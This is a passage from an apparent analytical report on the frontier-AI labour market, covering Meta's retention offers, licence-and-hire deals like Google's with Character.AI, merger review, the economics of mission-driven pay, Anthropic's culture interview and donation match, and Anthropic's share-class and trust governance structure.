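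Meta had not normally made counter-offers to engineers who resigned, but it began offering some senior ones extra shares worth $400,000 to more than $1 million, vesting over about three years. Gergely confirmed three cases in which an engineer with an offer from Anthropic received a counter-offer of more than $1 million. Two refused, and the third accepted but left for Anthropic a month later, forfeiting the grant.

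In another case, an engineer resigned from Meta to take a lower-paid job at Google. Meta made a counter-offer that included a large grant of shares. The engineer showed the figure to Google, which raised its own offer above Meta's, and the engineer left for Google.

These accounts come from a few people who had decided to leave or were thinking about it, so they can't show how common the problem was, only that an unwanted assignment can cancel the effect of a large grant. Kan and colleagues defend the reassignment, arguing that making good training tasks has become difficult and valuable work, and that 3,000 engineers doing it could give Meta an advantage over companies that have to buy such data. The new group might improve Meta's models even if the way Meta created it drove engineers away.

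The reorganisation mostly affected people who had never received the famous offers. A retention grant of $1 million over three years gave an engineer about $333,000 a year, less than a hundredth of Deitke's reported annual pay. There is less evidence that reorganisation drove out the expensive recruits. Kan and colleagues report that one member of a three-person team that Meta hired from OpenAI in April 2026 to expand its computing had left by July because of the infrastructure group's culture. No such reason is public for Knight and Tulloch.

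### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Meta recruited most of these people by offering them jobs directly. In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company instead pays a start-up for a licence to its technology and hires the start-up's leaders without buying the company. Google used this method in August 2024 to rehire Noam Shazeer.

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models. In 2021 he and Daniel De Freitas left to found Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. Three years later the company had millions of users, but training its own models was becoming more expensive.

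Google agreed to pay Character.AI about $2.7 billion and received a non-exclusive licence to its technology, so the start-up could still license it to others. Character.AI then used most of the money to buy out its investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees left to join Google. The remaining staff kept the company and its app running under an interim chief executive.

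The founders and investors do well from such a deal. The Wall Street Journal reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his Character.AI shares, in addition to whatever Google paid him as an employee. The investors received about two and a half times the price set in the company's last funding round, less than 18 months earlier.

Ordinary employees' payouts depend on the contract. Suppose a start-up with 100 million shares receives a licence fee of $2.5 billion and pays it all out at $25 a share. One of its engineers has options on 10,000 shares at an exercise price of $5, and half of them have vested. The engineer makes $100,000 on the vested half. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer would usually convert the other half into rights to its own shares. In a licence-and-hire deal, if the large company doesn't hire the engineer, the engineer is left with options on 5,000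 shares in a start-up that has lost its founders and paid out its cash. If the start-up instead keeps the fee to fund its business, the engineer may get nothing right away, even for the vested half.

Four deals show how much the terms can vary. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have confirmed the licences and the hiring, but the sums come from press reports.

| Buyer and start-up | Date | Reported payment | Who moved | What happened to the rest |
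|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Two co-founders and most of about 70 staff | Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million | Chief executive, other co-founders and part of the team | Adept continued with a smaller staff |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 staff | About 100 people kept the app running |
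| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff | Cognition bought the company three days later |

Inflection's investors got back slightly more than they had put in, and Adept's roughly broke even. The deals let them exit companies that could no longer afford to compete at the frontier. About $30 million of Microsoft's payment was reportedly for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring.

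Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, shows the risk to ordinary staff most clearly. OpenAI had agreed to buy the whole company for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed. Google then hired the leaders and about 40 others in a $2.4 billion deal. TechCrunch reported that roughly half of the money went to investors and half to pay packages for the people Google hired, while many of the other 250 or so employees, especially recent recruits, at first expected nothing. Cognition, a rival, bought what remained of the company and promised that every employee would benefit financially and that their shares would vest immediately. The remaining staff did much better than they had feared only because a second buyer appeared. Within a month, Cognition had laid off 30 of them and offered the others money to leave.

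It is also unclear how much Google gained. A year after the deal, Kan and colleagues judged that Google was still far from having a compelling AI coding agent.

### Merger review

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the US competition authorities before large acquisitions of voting shares or assets, and normally wait 30 days before completing them. The threshold was $126.4 million in 2025, so buying Character.AI outright would have required a filing. A non-exclusive licence generally doesn't count as an acquisition of assets, because the start-up can still use and license its technology. Hiring people doesn't count either. A company can therefore get most of what it wants from a start-up within days.

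Meta's investment in Scale AI took a different form but had a similar advantage, since purchases of non-voting shares do not normally require a filing. A company's reason for choosing such a structure is hard to prove. The company may fear that regulators would block the deal, or it may only want to move fast because researchers might accept another offer during a long review.

The Clayton Act forbids acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially reduce competition, whether or not the parties had to report them, so the authorities can investigate an unreported deal afterwards. They would still have to persuade a court that a licence combined with mass hiring amounts to an acquisition.

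Britain's competition authority accepted that argument in the Inflection case. In September 2024 it decided that Microsoft had in effect merged with part of Inflection, because it had hired nearly the whole team and licensed Inflection's technology. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and was not a strong competitor. Germany's authority also regarded the deal as a merger but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for it to intervene. The European Commission dropped its review after a court ruling in another case restricted its power to examine mergers below the usual size thresholds.

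The American inquiries have been less conclusive. In 2024 the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission was looking into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid review. Google replied that it had no ownership stake in the start-up. Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman, said in January 2026 that his agency would look more closely at such deals. At that point neither agency had announced a case against any of the four.

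### Shazeer's second departure

At Google, Shazeer became a vice-president and led the Gemini models with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. He left for OpenAI after about 22 months back at Google. Quartz (2026) and ITWeb reported the move on 18 June 2026, and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) dates his announcement to the same week.

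The $2.7 billion also brought Google De Freitas, about 30 other people and the licence, so dividing it by Shazeer's 22 months, which gives about $123 million a month, overstates what Google paid for him. Shazeer helped to lead work on Google's most important models during a period when they improved a great deal. Google might have judged the deal a success even if it had known when he would leave.

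Google kept the licence, but its value had probably fallen. If the earlier estimate is right that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 each year, a method from August 2024 would need more than five times as much computing as a current one by June 2026. Shazeer took his newer knowledge to OpenAI, within the limits of trade-secret law. It is not public whether he gave up unvested Google shares or whether OpenAI replaced them.

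### Starting a laboratory instead

In the earlier bidding example, the researcher's pay depended partly on what a second lab would offer. A researcher with a strong enough reputation can also raise money and start a company. This raises the minimum an employer has to pay, because the researcher can compare a job offer with a founder's stake.

A researcher who owned 5 per cent of a new laboratory that investors value at $12 billion would have a stake worth $600 million on paper. If the stake had only a one-in-four chance of ever paying that much, and otherwise paid nothing, its expected value would be $150 million, well below a package of $250 million over four years.

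But founders whose company fails can usually go back to a frontier lab. If the researcher could give up after two years and earn $50 million a year for the next two, they would still make $100 million if the company failed. That raises the expected value of starting the company to $225 million, close to the $250 million job. The calculation ignores the researcher's salary as a founder and the chance that the market for researchers collapses. It still helps explain why people start laboratories with poor odds and why so many return to their former employers.

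Despite its very high valuation, Safe Superintelligence lost one of its three founders when Gross left for Meta in the summer of 2025. Meta hired him without buying the company, which stayed independent. Sutskever, its main scientist, took over as chief executive.

Thinking Machines Lab lost more people. In July 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. TNW reports that Zuckerberg offered only about $1 billion for the company at around the same time, which is hard to reconcile with that valuation. The press may have confused the offer for the company with the one for Tulloch. If so, the popular claim that Meta was willing to spend more on individual employees than on the whole start-up is also wrong.

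The company had six co-founders. Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Metz and Barret Zoph left for OpenAI in January 2026. By April, TNW had counted nine departures from the wider founding team: five to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI. Lilian Weng left in the summer, which left Murati and John Schulman as the only remaining co-founders.

Rivals' offers do not explain all four co-founders' departures. Murati reportedly dismissed Zoph. Weng said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused role, according to Axios. A founder has to raise money, manage staff and deal with customers, so someone who mainly wants to do research may prefer a senior job in someone else's laboratory.

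The larger labs did not keep all of these founders either. In August 2026 Zoph left OpenAI for Google and Metz left OpenAI for Meta, each after about seven months, and Tulloch announced his departure from Meta a few weeks later, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Some people may change employers often, in which case their departures from Thinking Machines are weak evidence of how good an employer it was.

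The big companies also lose people to new laboratories. LeCun raised about $1 billion for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris and drew its founding team almost entirely from Meta's research staff, according to TNW. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to start a company. Dean had worked at Google since 1999 and had led Gemini with Shazeer, who also left, for a rival. Google had therefore lost two of the three people in charge of its main models within about two months.

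## Mission as a reason to join, and the interviews that test for it

Two of the Meta engineers with job offers from Anthropic turned down more than $1 million in extra shares that Meta offered them to stay. They may have expected Anthropic's shares to rise faster, disliked their work at Meta, or cared about Anthropic's mission. Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the pay a worker gives up to take a job with attractive features. A stated mission can create one if enough good candidates believe in it.

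### Pay given up for a purpose

Comparing different people's salaries won't reveal such a discount, because the most able people tend to get both better pay and better conditions. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern avoided this problem by surveying young biologists who had received several job offers, including ones they had turned down, and comparing the offers made to each person. Employers that let their researchers publish offered the same biologist about 25 per cent less than employers that did not. The discount disappeared when Stern compared offers across different people.

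Publishing also helps a scientist's career, so some of the biologists may have accepted less money at first to earn more later. A social mission, by contrast, mostly benefits other people. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List tested its effect in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). They set up a real data-entry company and varied the wage and whether the company presented the work as socially useful. Among more than 1,100 job seekers, the social message raised the number of applicants by 25 per cent, about as much as a 36 per cent higher wage would, and the people it attracted were more productive.

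Vanessa Burbano's *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016) found that workers on two online job marketplaces were willing to work for less after learning about an employer's social responsibility. On one of the sites, the best performers gave up the most. The experiments are good evidence that purpose can substitute for some pay, but the jobs were short and poorly paid, so the results can't show how much purpose is worth to someone with a seven-figure offer.

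Nobody has published a version of Stern's study for frontier labs. Anthropic records much less stock expense per employee than OpenAI did in 2025, which is consistent with employees accepting lower pay because of Anthropic's mission. But candidates who expected Anthropic's shares to rise quickly would have accepted smaller grants for purely financial reasons.

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, 2005) models what an employer gains from workers who share its mission. In a simplified version, the worker's effort e is the probability that a project succeeds, and effort costs the worker e²/2. If the project succeeds, the employer gains π and pays a bonus b, and the worker also gets satisfaction worth θ. The worker does best by choosing e = b + θ. Knowing this, the employer does best by setting b = (π − θ)/2.

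Let π be 0.8, with amounts in millions of dollars. A worker who doesn't care about the mission (θ = 0) gets a bonus of $400,000 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. A worker with θ = 0.4 gets a bonus of $200,000 but succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The employer's expected profit rises from $160,000 to $360,000, because it pays less per success and has more successes.

Competition then pushes up both bonuses. If a rival offers either worker a job worth $320,000 to them after the cost of effort, the first employer has to raise b + θ to 0.8 to keep them. That requires a bonus of $800,000 for the indifferent worker, which leaves the employer no profit, and $400,000 for the motivated one. The difference stays at θ however high the bidding goes. A shared mission therefore gives an employer an advantage of fixed size, which is large compared with an ordinary salary but tiny compared with a $250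 million package.

Besley and Ghatak take workers' values as given. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton argue in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (2005) that an employer can change them. Workers who see themselves as insiders feel uncomfortable doing less than their best, so they need less financial reward to work hard. Akerlof and Kranton's examples include army officer training at West Point, which is designed to make cadets think of themselves as soldiers.

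Anthropic seems to be trying something similar. Its staff call themselves "Ants", according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (EditorDavid, 2026). Every two weeks Dario Amodei, the chief executive, talks to the company for an hour from a three- or four-page document (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*). Staff call these talks "Dario Vision Quests".

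### How very high pay changes who applies

In a hypothetical labour market, 1,000 qualified engineers can each earn $500,000 a year elsewhere. Two hundred of them would give up to $150,000 a year of that to work on one lab's mission, and the other 800 would give up nothing. If the lab offers $400,000, only the 200 apply, so it saves $100,000 a year on each hire and doesn't need to ask anyone about their motives. If it offers $600,000, all 1,000 apply, and four in five do not share the mission.

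The discount also shrinks as a proportion of pay. At a market rate of $500,000, the 200 would accept 30 per cent less to work on the mission. If a rival offered them $5 million, they would leave unless the lab paid at least $4.85 million, a discount of only 3 per cent. Mission is therefore most useful for recruiting when pay is modest. A lab that pays very well needs another way to tell which applicants care about the mission.

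One assumption in this example probably fails for people who are already rich, because they may give up far more than $150,000 for work they believe in. A mission could then help a company keep wealthy employees even once the mission has little effect on who joins.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether high pay attracts the wrong people. Erika Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) varied what applicants in rural Uganda expected to earn as health promoters. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged the most socially motivated, who stayed longer and performed better when hired. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi, found that higher salaries for government jobs in Mexico attracted abler applicants who were at least as interested in public service. Deserranno's applicants knew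 little about a newly created job and treated the pay as a clue to the job's purpose. Candidates may do the same with a frontier lab when they hear more about its share price than about its research.

### What the companies tell recruits

The companies have described their purpose and way of working in charters, careers pages, job advertisements and public letters.

| Company | Stated purpose | Stated way of working |
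|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | "Intense and scrappy", with a narrow focus on building that intelligence |
| Anthropic | Develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit | Mission first, with close cooperation between teams |
| Google DeepMind | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Scientists and engineers from many fields working together |
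| Meta | Bring personal superintelligence to everyone | A small group with a high concentration of talent |
| xAI | Understand the universe | A flat organisation in which everyone does hands-on work |
| Safe Superintelligence | Build a safe superintelligence | One product, with no short-term commercial pressure |

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have almost the same purpose, so a candidate who wants AI to benefit humanity can't choose between them on that basis. Meta's purpose is more distinctive. In a public letter in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg favored tools that individuals direct for their own ends over what he described as other companies' plan to automate all valuable work centrally.

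A candidate learns more from a mission statement if it names something the company would give up. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to general intelligence first and to help it instead, though OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified. Safe Superintelligence said at its launch in 2024 that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this plan might change. The one-line missions of Google DeepMind and xAI don't name anything the company would give up, and neither did Zuckerberg's letter.

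Anthropic makes the strongest claims about sacrifice. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had given up revenue and "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). He also wrote that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company has refused a contract giving the US military unrestricted use of its models, and has limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop*, an August 2026 report on Anthropic's hiring, notes that these decisions may not have cost it money overall, since its Claude app topped the US download charts after the dispute with the military.

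Earlier in 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company blamed competitive pressure and a lack of regulation.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the company's listing documents play down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also takes them to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training for as long as safety required. Companies write prospectuses for investors, which may explain the difference in tone, but a candidate who cares about the mission would want to know which version the company will follow.

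Amodei also uses recruits to put pressure on rivals. When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He said in 2024 that after hearing this about five times, a rival "gets really sick of it" and sets up a team to do the same thing. If this works, Anthropic gradually loses the recruiting advantage the practice gave it, which Amodei presents as the aim. But the recruits' explanations are weak evidence of why they chose Anthropic, because their new chief executive has suggested what to say.

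### Anthropic's culture interview

Every candidate at Anthropic has an interview about values in addition to the technical ones. In the most discussed question, the interviewer asks how the candidate would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. One applicant described this version to Axios, while others remembered a milder question about safety choices that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers but does not fully script them, which would explain the difference.

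Interviewers also ask how candidates dealt with a moral quandary they faced. Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's hiring, says the questions become more personal as the interview goes on. Interviewers keep asking why candidates made particular choices, and they welcome signs of real struggle. Candidates can gain a lot by criticising the company with good arguments. Those who discuss only the risks of particular products, and not what powerful AI could do to the world, are unlikely to pass.

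The company nominates ordinary employees from any department to conduct these interviews. Huxiu reports that a low score from one of them is enough to reject a candidate who has passed every technical round. Nick Lewis, who ran Anthropic's recruiting for sales and similar roles, told the venture capital firm SignalFire that interviewers need at least 30 days at the company and several stages of training. Thirty days is very little time to learn a culture well enough to judge whether others fit it. Lewis also said, in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), that Anthropic was comfortable turning away top talent that didn't share its mission. He was describing a company he recruited for, and nobody has published how many candidates it rejects for this reason.

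Not everyone reacts well to the interview. A writer on Blind, a site where employees post anonymously, told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. They said they wanted to do good while building a business that could last, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. An Anthropic hiring manager called it "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview" in a text message to an unsuccessful candidate, according to the Washington Post report that EditorDavid quotes.

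The evidence conflicts on when Anthropic introduced the stock question. News reports in August 2026 gave the impression that the company had added it because its listing was about to make employees rich, and two former employees told Axios that the question had not previously been part of the process. But posts on Blind indicate that candidates heard it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said about two years before the news reports that there had been a culture interview "since day one", and an archived copy of the careers page shows that Anthropic was using one by May 2022.

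These accounts can both be true if the interview is old and the question about worthless stock is newer. The former employees may have left before 2025, or they may never have encountered the question, which interviewers could skip. Most likely, Anthropic has always screened for values and was asking some candidates the stock question at least several months before the press noticed.

### When rehearsed answers defeat the screen

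A candidate who cares about the mission and one who wants the shares can both easily say that they would accept a stock price of zero. Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a signal separates two kinds of people only if it is easier for one kind to send, so an interviewer can't use this answer to tell the two candidates apart.

Suppose 1,000 candidates pass the technical rounds and 300 of them share the lab's mission. If the culture interview passes 80 per cent of those who share it and 20 per cent of those who don't, 240 of the 380 people who pass share the mission. That is 63 per cent, about twice the 30 per cent among all the candidates interviewed. If those who don't share the mission learn good answers and 60 per cent of them pass, the proportion falls to 240 of 660, or 36 per cent. This is hardly better than choosing at random, and the lab has still rejected 60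 people who share the mission.

Candidates have a strong reason to prepare for interviews. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, writes that some pay more than $4,000 for private coaching. Aline Lerner, whose company Interviewing.io sells interview preparation and so benefits from the argument, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises a salary by $200,000. On her figures, a $4,000 course pays for itself within a year if it raises the chance of getting the job by two percentage points, before counting any equity. Much of the coaching consists of mock interviews with engineers, so it probably helps more with technical questions than with moral ones.

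Detailed questions about a candidate's past are harder to prepare for than questions about their opinions. A candidate can memorise a view on AI risk in an evening, but an invented story about a moral dilemma has to stay consistent through ten minutes of questions about who else was involved and what happened next. Past sacrifices are even better evidence if the interviewer can check them. Huxiu reports that Peter Bailis left his post as chief technology officer of the software company Workday in 2025 to become an ordinary engineer at Anthropic. He gave up a senior title, but Anthropic's share price rose so much afterwards that the move may well have made him richer, so it is hard to tell how far he acted on belief and how far on financial judgement.

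The stock question can also penalize honesty. A thoughtful candidate might be miserable about losing a fortune and still support the decision, and a safety-minded company needs people like that. If interviewers want to hear that the money wouldn't matter, they will reject some honest candidates in favor of good liars. The question is more useful if they judge how the candidate reasons about the conflict, at least until coaches learn to teach that reasoning too.

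The interview can also screen people out by putting them off. Someone who finds talk of saving humanity embarrassing may withdraw or choose another offer, even if they could have faked the answers. That protects the culture, but it may also remove people who would challenge it. A former employee told the Washington Post that staff see themselves as the responsible ones, so they think it is responsible for the company to gain more power. An interview that selects for sincere belief in Anthropic's mission could reinforce that thinking, even though candidates get credit for criticism.

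SignalFire credits the mission and careful hiring for Anthropic's high retention, but fast-rising shares would also have kept people from leaving. A proper test would compare culture-interview scores with what employees later did, such as how long they stayed once they could sell their shares. Anthropic has the data but has not published such a comparison.

### Recruits who come for the money

In February 2026 Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he spent up to 40 per cent of his time on culture, and that everyone at the company had faith that their colleagues were there "for the right reason". By August he had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons, a source told Axios. The report of his doubts rests on that one anonymous source, but his later public remarks are consistent with it. In November he told Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, that he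 was spending 40 to 50 per cent of his time on talent and culture and turned away brilliant candidates who would not fit in, according to Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026).

The simple model of the applicant pool predicts this problem. When Anthropic was small and its shares were speculative, joining it usually meant taking a risk for a cause. Fore reports that by late 2026 an estimated 598 employees other than the founders, about 11 per cent of the staff, held more than $100 million each. In February 2026, a human resources specialist in London announced that she was joining the company. She received more than 1,000 LinkedIn connection requests and had to ask job seekers to stop calling her mobile phone.

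*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tension between "IPO hopefuls" and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of Anthropic's early supporters came from that movement. A recruit who wants to get rich may still write excellent code, and the difference in motives usually won't matter, but it would if the company had to choose between safety and its share price. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so employees' motives could affect that choice.

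Amodei also has commercial reasons to stress the mission. Digital Journal's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026) reported that he presented safety and a "no jerks" culture to prospective investors before the listing. If staff work harder or accept less pay because they believe in a company, its shareholders benefit.

### The donation match

Anthropic can also attract people who share its aims by adding to the equity that employees give to charity. Candidates can't get this benefit by rehearsing answers. Under the reported terms, for people who joined between 2021 and 2024, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar given, on up to half of their equity. For people who joined from 2025 onwards, it adds one dollar for every dollar, on up to a quarter. Early employees have kept the older terms.

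Take two employees who each have $10 million of stock and give the maximum.

| | Early hire | Later hire |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Anthropic adds | $15 million | $2.5 million |
| Charities receive | $20 million | $5 million |
| Employee keeps | $5 million | $7.5 million |

The match can be worth a great deal, but only to someone willing to give money away. Someone who values a dollar for a favourite charity as much as 60 cents for themselves would keep the whole $10 million if there were no match. On the early terms, they would give half, and the package would be worth $17 million to them (the $5 million they keep plus 60 per cent of the $20 million the charity receives). On the later terms, it would be worth $10.5 million. Ignoring tax, an early hire is better off giving if they value a charity's dollar at more than 25 cents. For a later hire, the threshold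 is 50 cents.

Under the theory, an employer with a mission should offer this kind of pay. It makes an offer more valuable to generous people but not to others, and employees have to give up shares of their own to benefit. It doesn't select for belief in Anthropic's mission, since people can be generous towards other causes. The newer terms also make it much less attractive. In the example, the match adds $7 million to the early package and only $500,000 to the later one.

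Under the old terms, matching an early hire's maximum donation costs Anthropic an extra 150 per cent of the value of that person's equity, compared with 25 per cent for a later hire. By Sacra's figures, the match cost about $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than Anthropic spent on its employees' pay. The cost is unlikely to be that high every quarter, because it depends on when employees give and on the share price.

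The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* described the match as a non-cash expense, so Anthropic presumably pays it in shares, leaving the other shareholders with a slightly smaller part of the company. At May's valuation of $965 billion, $2 billion was about 0.2 per cent of the company.

The founders' promised gifts are far larger. All seven have committed to giving away 80 per cent of their wealth, according to Fore. At the listing price, the pledges would come to roughly $111 billion. Amodei has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The pledges may help with recruitment, because a chief executive who keeps everything would find it harder to ask candidates whether they could bear to lose their shares. But a pledge has a much lower immediate cost than a completed gift, and a founder with $25 billion would still have $5 billion after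 giving away 80 per cent.

Critics object that this giving ties AI safety charities to the company whose conduct some of them are supposed to scrutinise. Anthropic's employees are likely to provide a substantial share of the money that effective altruists give, and AI safety is one of the movement's main causes. Even without being threatened, a research group that depends on these donors has a reason to soften a report that might lower Anthropic's share price or offend the people who work there.

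Anthropic's defenders can reply that the donors are thousands of individuals with different views, and that many of these groups might otherwise have no comparable source of money. Nolan also reports a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it, so the prospect of donations has not silenced everyone. Criticism that nobody published is harder to detect. A charity can end its direct interest in the share price by selling donated shares as soon as it is allowed to, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the employees who gave them if it hopes for another gift next year.

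## Company control structures as a promise to employees

Dario Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A recruit who accepts less pay because of that promise gives up the money before learning whether the company meant it. Anthropic can question candidates at length about their past choices, but candidates can't check what its founders will do in five years, when a rival may be ahead and shareholders may be impatient, and the founders may not know either.

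A legal structure can make a promise more believable if breaking that promise would be expensive. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer modelled this in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). A non-profit's founder can't take its profits in cash, and so has less to gain by cutting quality once donors have given money or employees have committed. Donors and employees know this and offer better terms, so even a selfish founder may do better by choosing a non-profit. A founder's willingness to accept limits is therefore weak evidence of good intentions, though the limits may still restrain the founder.

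Suppose an engineer would give up $150,000 a year to work for a lab that develops AI responsibly, but sees a 60 per cent chance that the lab will drop its safeguards once they become costly. The lab's promise to develop AI responsibly is worth $60,000 a year to the engineer. If a control structure cuts that chance to 20 per cent, the promise is worth $120,000, and the lab can hire the engineer for $60,000 a year less.

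A control structure binds the founders only if getting round it would cost them more than they would gain. Suppose it would cost them $3 billion in delays, lawsuits and resignations. If they could gain $2 billion by releasing a model before its safety tests were complete, they would finish the tests, but if they could gain $10 billion, they would release it early. A structure that was strong enough for a start-up may therefore be too weak for a company worth $1.5 trillion, because the founders have more to gain by getting round it.

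### What such a structure needs

The people who hold the controlling rights must be independent, meaning they don't owe their position to the founders or gain much from a higher share price. They need powers, such as dismissing the chief executive, that nobody can take away when they try to use them. They also need information early enough to act on it, and the willingness to act when doing so could cause a public fight and lower the company's value. If each of these four conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding in a crisis, regardless of the others, all four would hold about 41 per cent of the time.

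It is easy to underrate how much a board's control depends on information. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argue that a person with the formal right to decide will often accept the proposal of a better-informed subordinate, who then has the real authority. A board that knows only what managers choose to tell it about a new model is in that position. Job candidates can learn a good deal about a board's independence and powers from legal documents, but they can't learn much about how well informed it is, or how willing it is to use those powers, until something goes wrong.

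### Anthropic's board, trust and founder share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must state a public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This status protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors weigh the purpose against profit, and in a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Some employees probably hold enough to qualify, but courts give directors wide discretion.

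The more unusual protections are in the share classes.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | Together, 49.9 per cent of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent of general votes | No |
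| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of the company's seven directors since February 2026. One of those seats needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own. The trust has five places for trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote. They must give a committee of the company's board advance notice of an appointment.

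The co-founders' share decides the other three seats. Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, hold two of them, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprinted Reuters report. A majority of the co-founders decides how to vote the share, so four of them can decide any general vote. If there is no majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

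A co-founder who quits, dies or sells too many shares can lose their place in the group, but Lichtenberg calculates that each could give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep a say. The arrangement ends once the group has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days. Issuing more shares does not dilute the 50.1 per cent.

The co-founders' real share of the vote is higher, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. About a third of those are non-voting shares held by Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund. The co-founders' 1.68 billion shares would then carry about 15 per cent of the Class A votes, giving them roughly 57 per cent of all votes.

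None of this lets the co-founders replace the directors whom the trust elects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing also expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They advise the company and choose directors, who oversee the managers. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss reprint from The Wall Street Journal, puts more weight on the trust's power to stop company decisions. In most cases the trust would have to do this through the directors it elects, who could outvote the others if they agreed among themselves.

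Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. The warning makes the promise to employees slightly more credible, because shareholders who were warned before they bought would find it harder to sue over a costly safety decision.

### What employees can vote on

Employees' Class E shares carry a vote "only on certain limited matters", according to the cover of Anthropic's filing. Those matters don't include electing directors. The trust chooses four directors, and holders of Class A and Class F shares choose three. No class of shareholders normally votes on business decisions such as whether to release a model.

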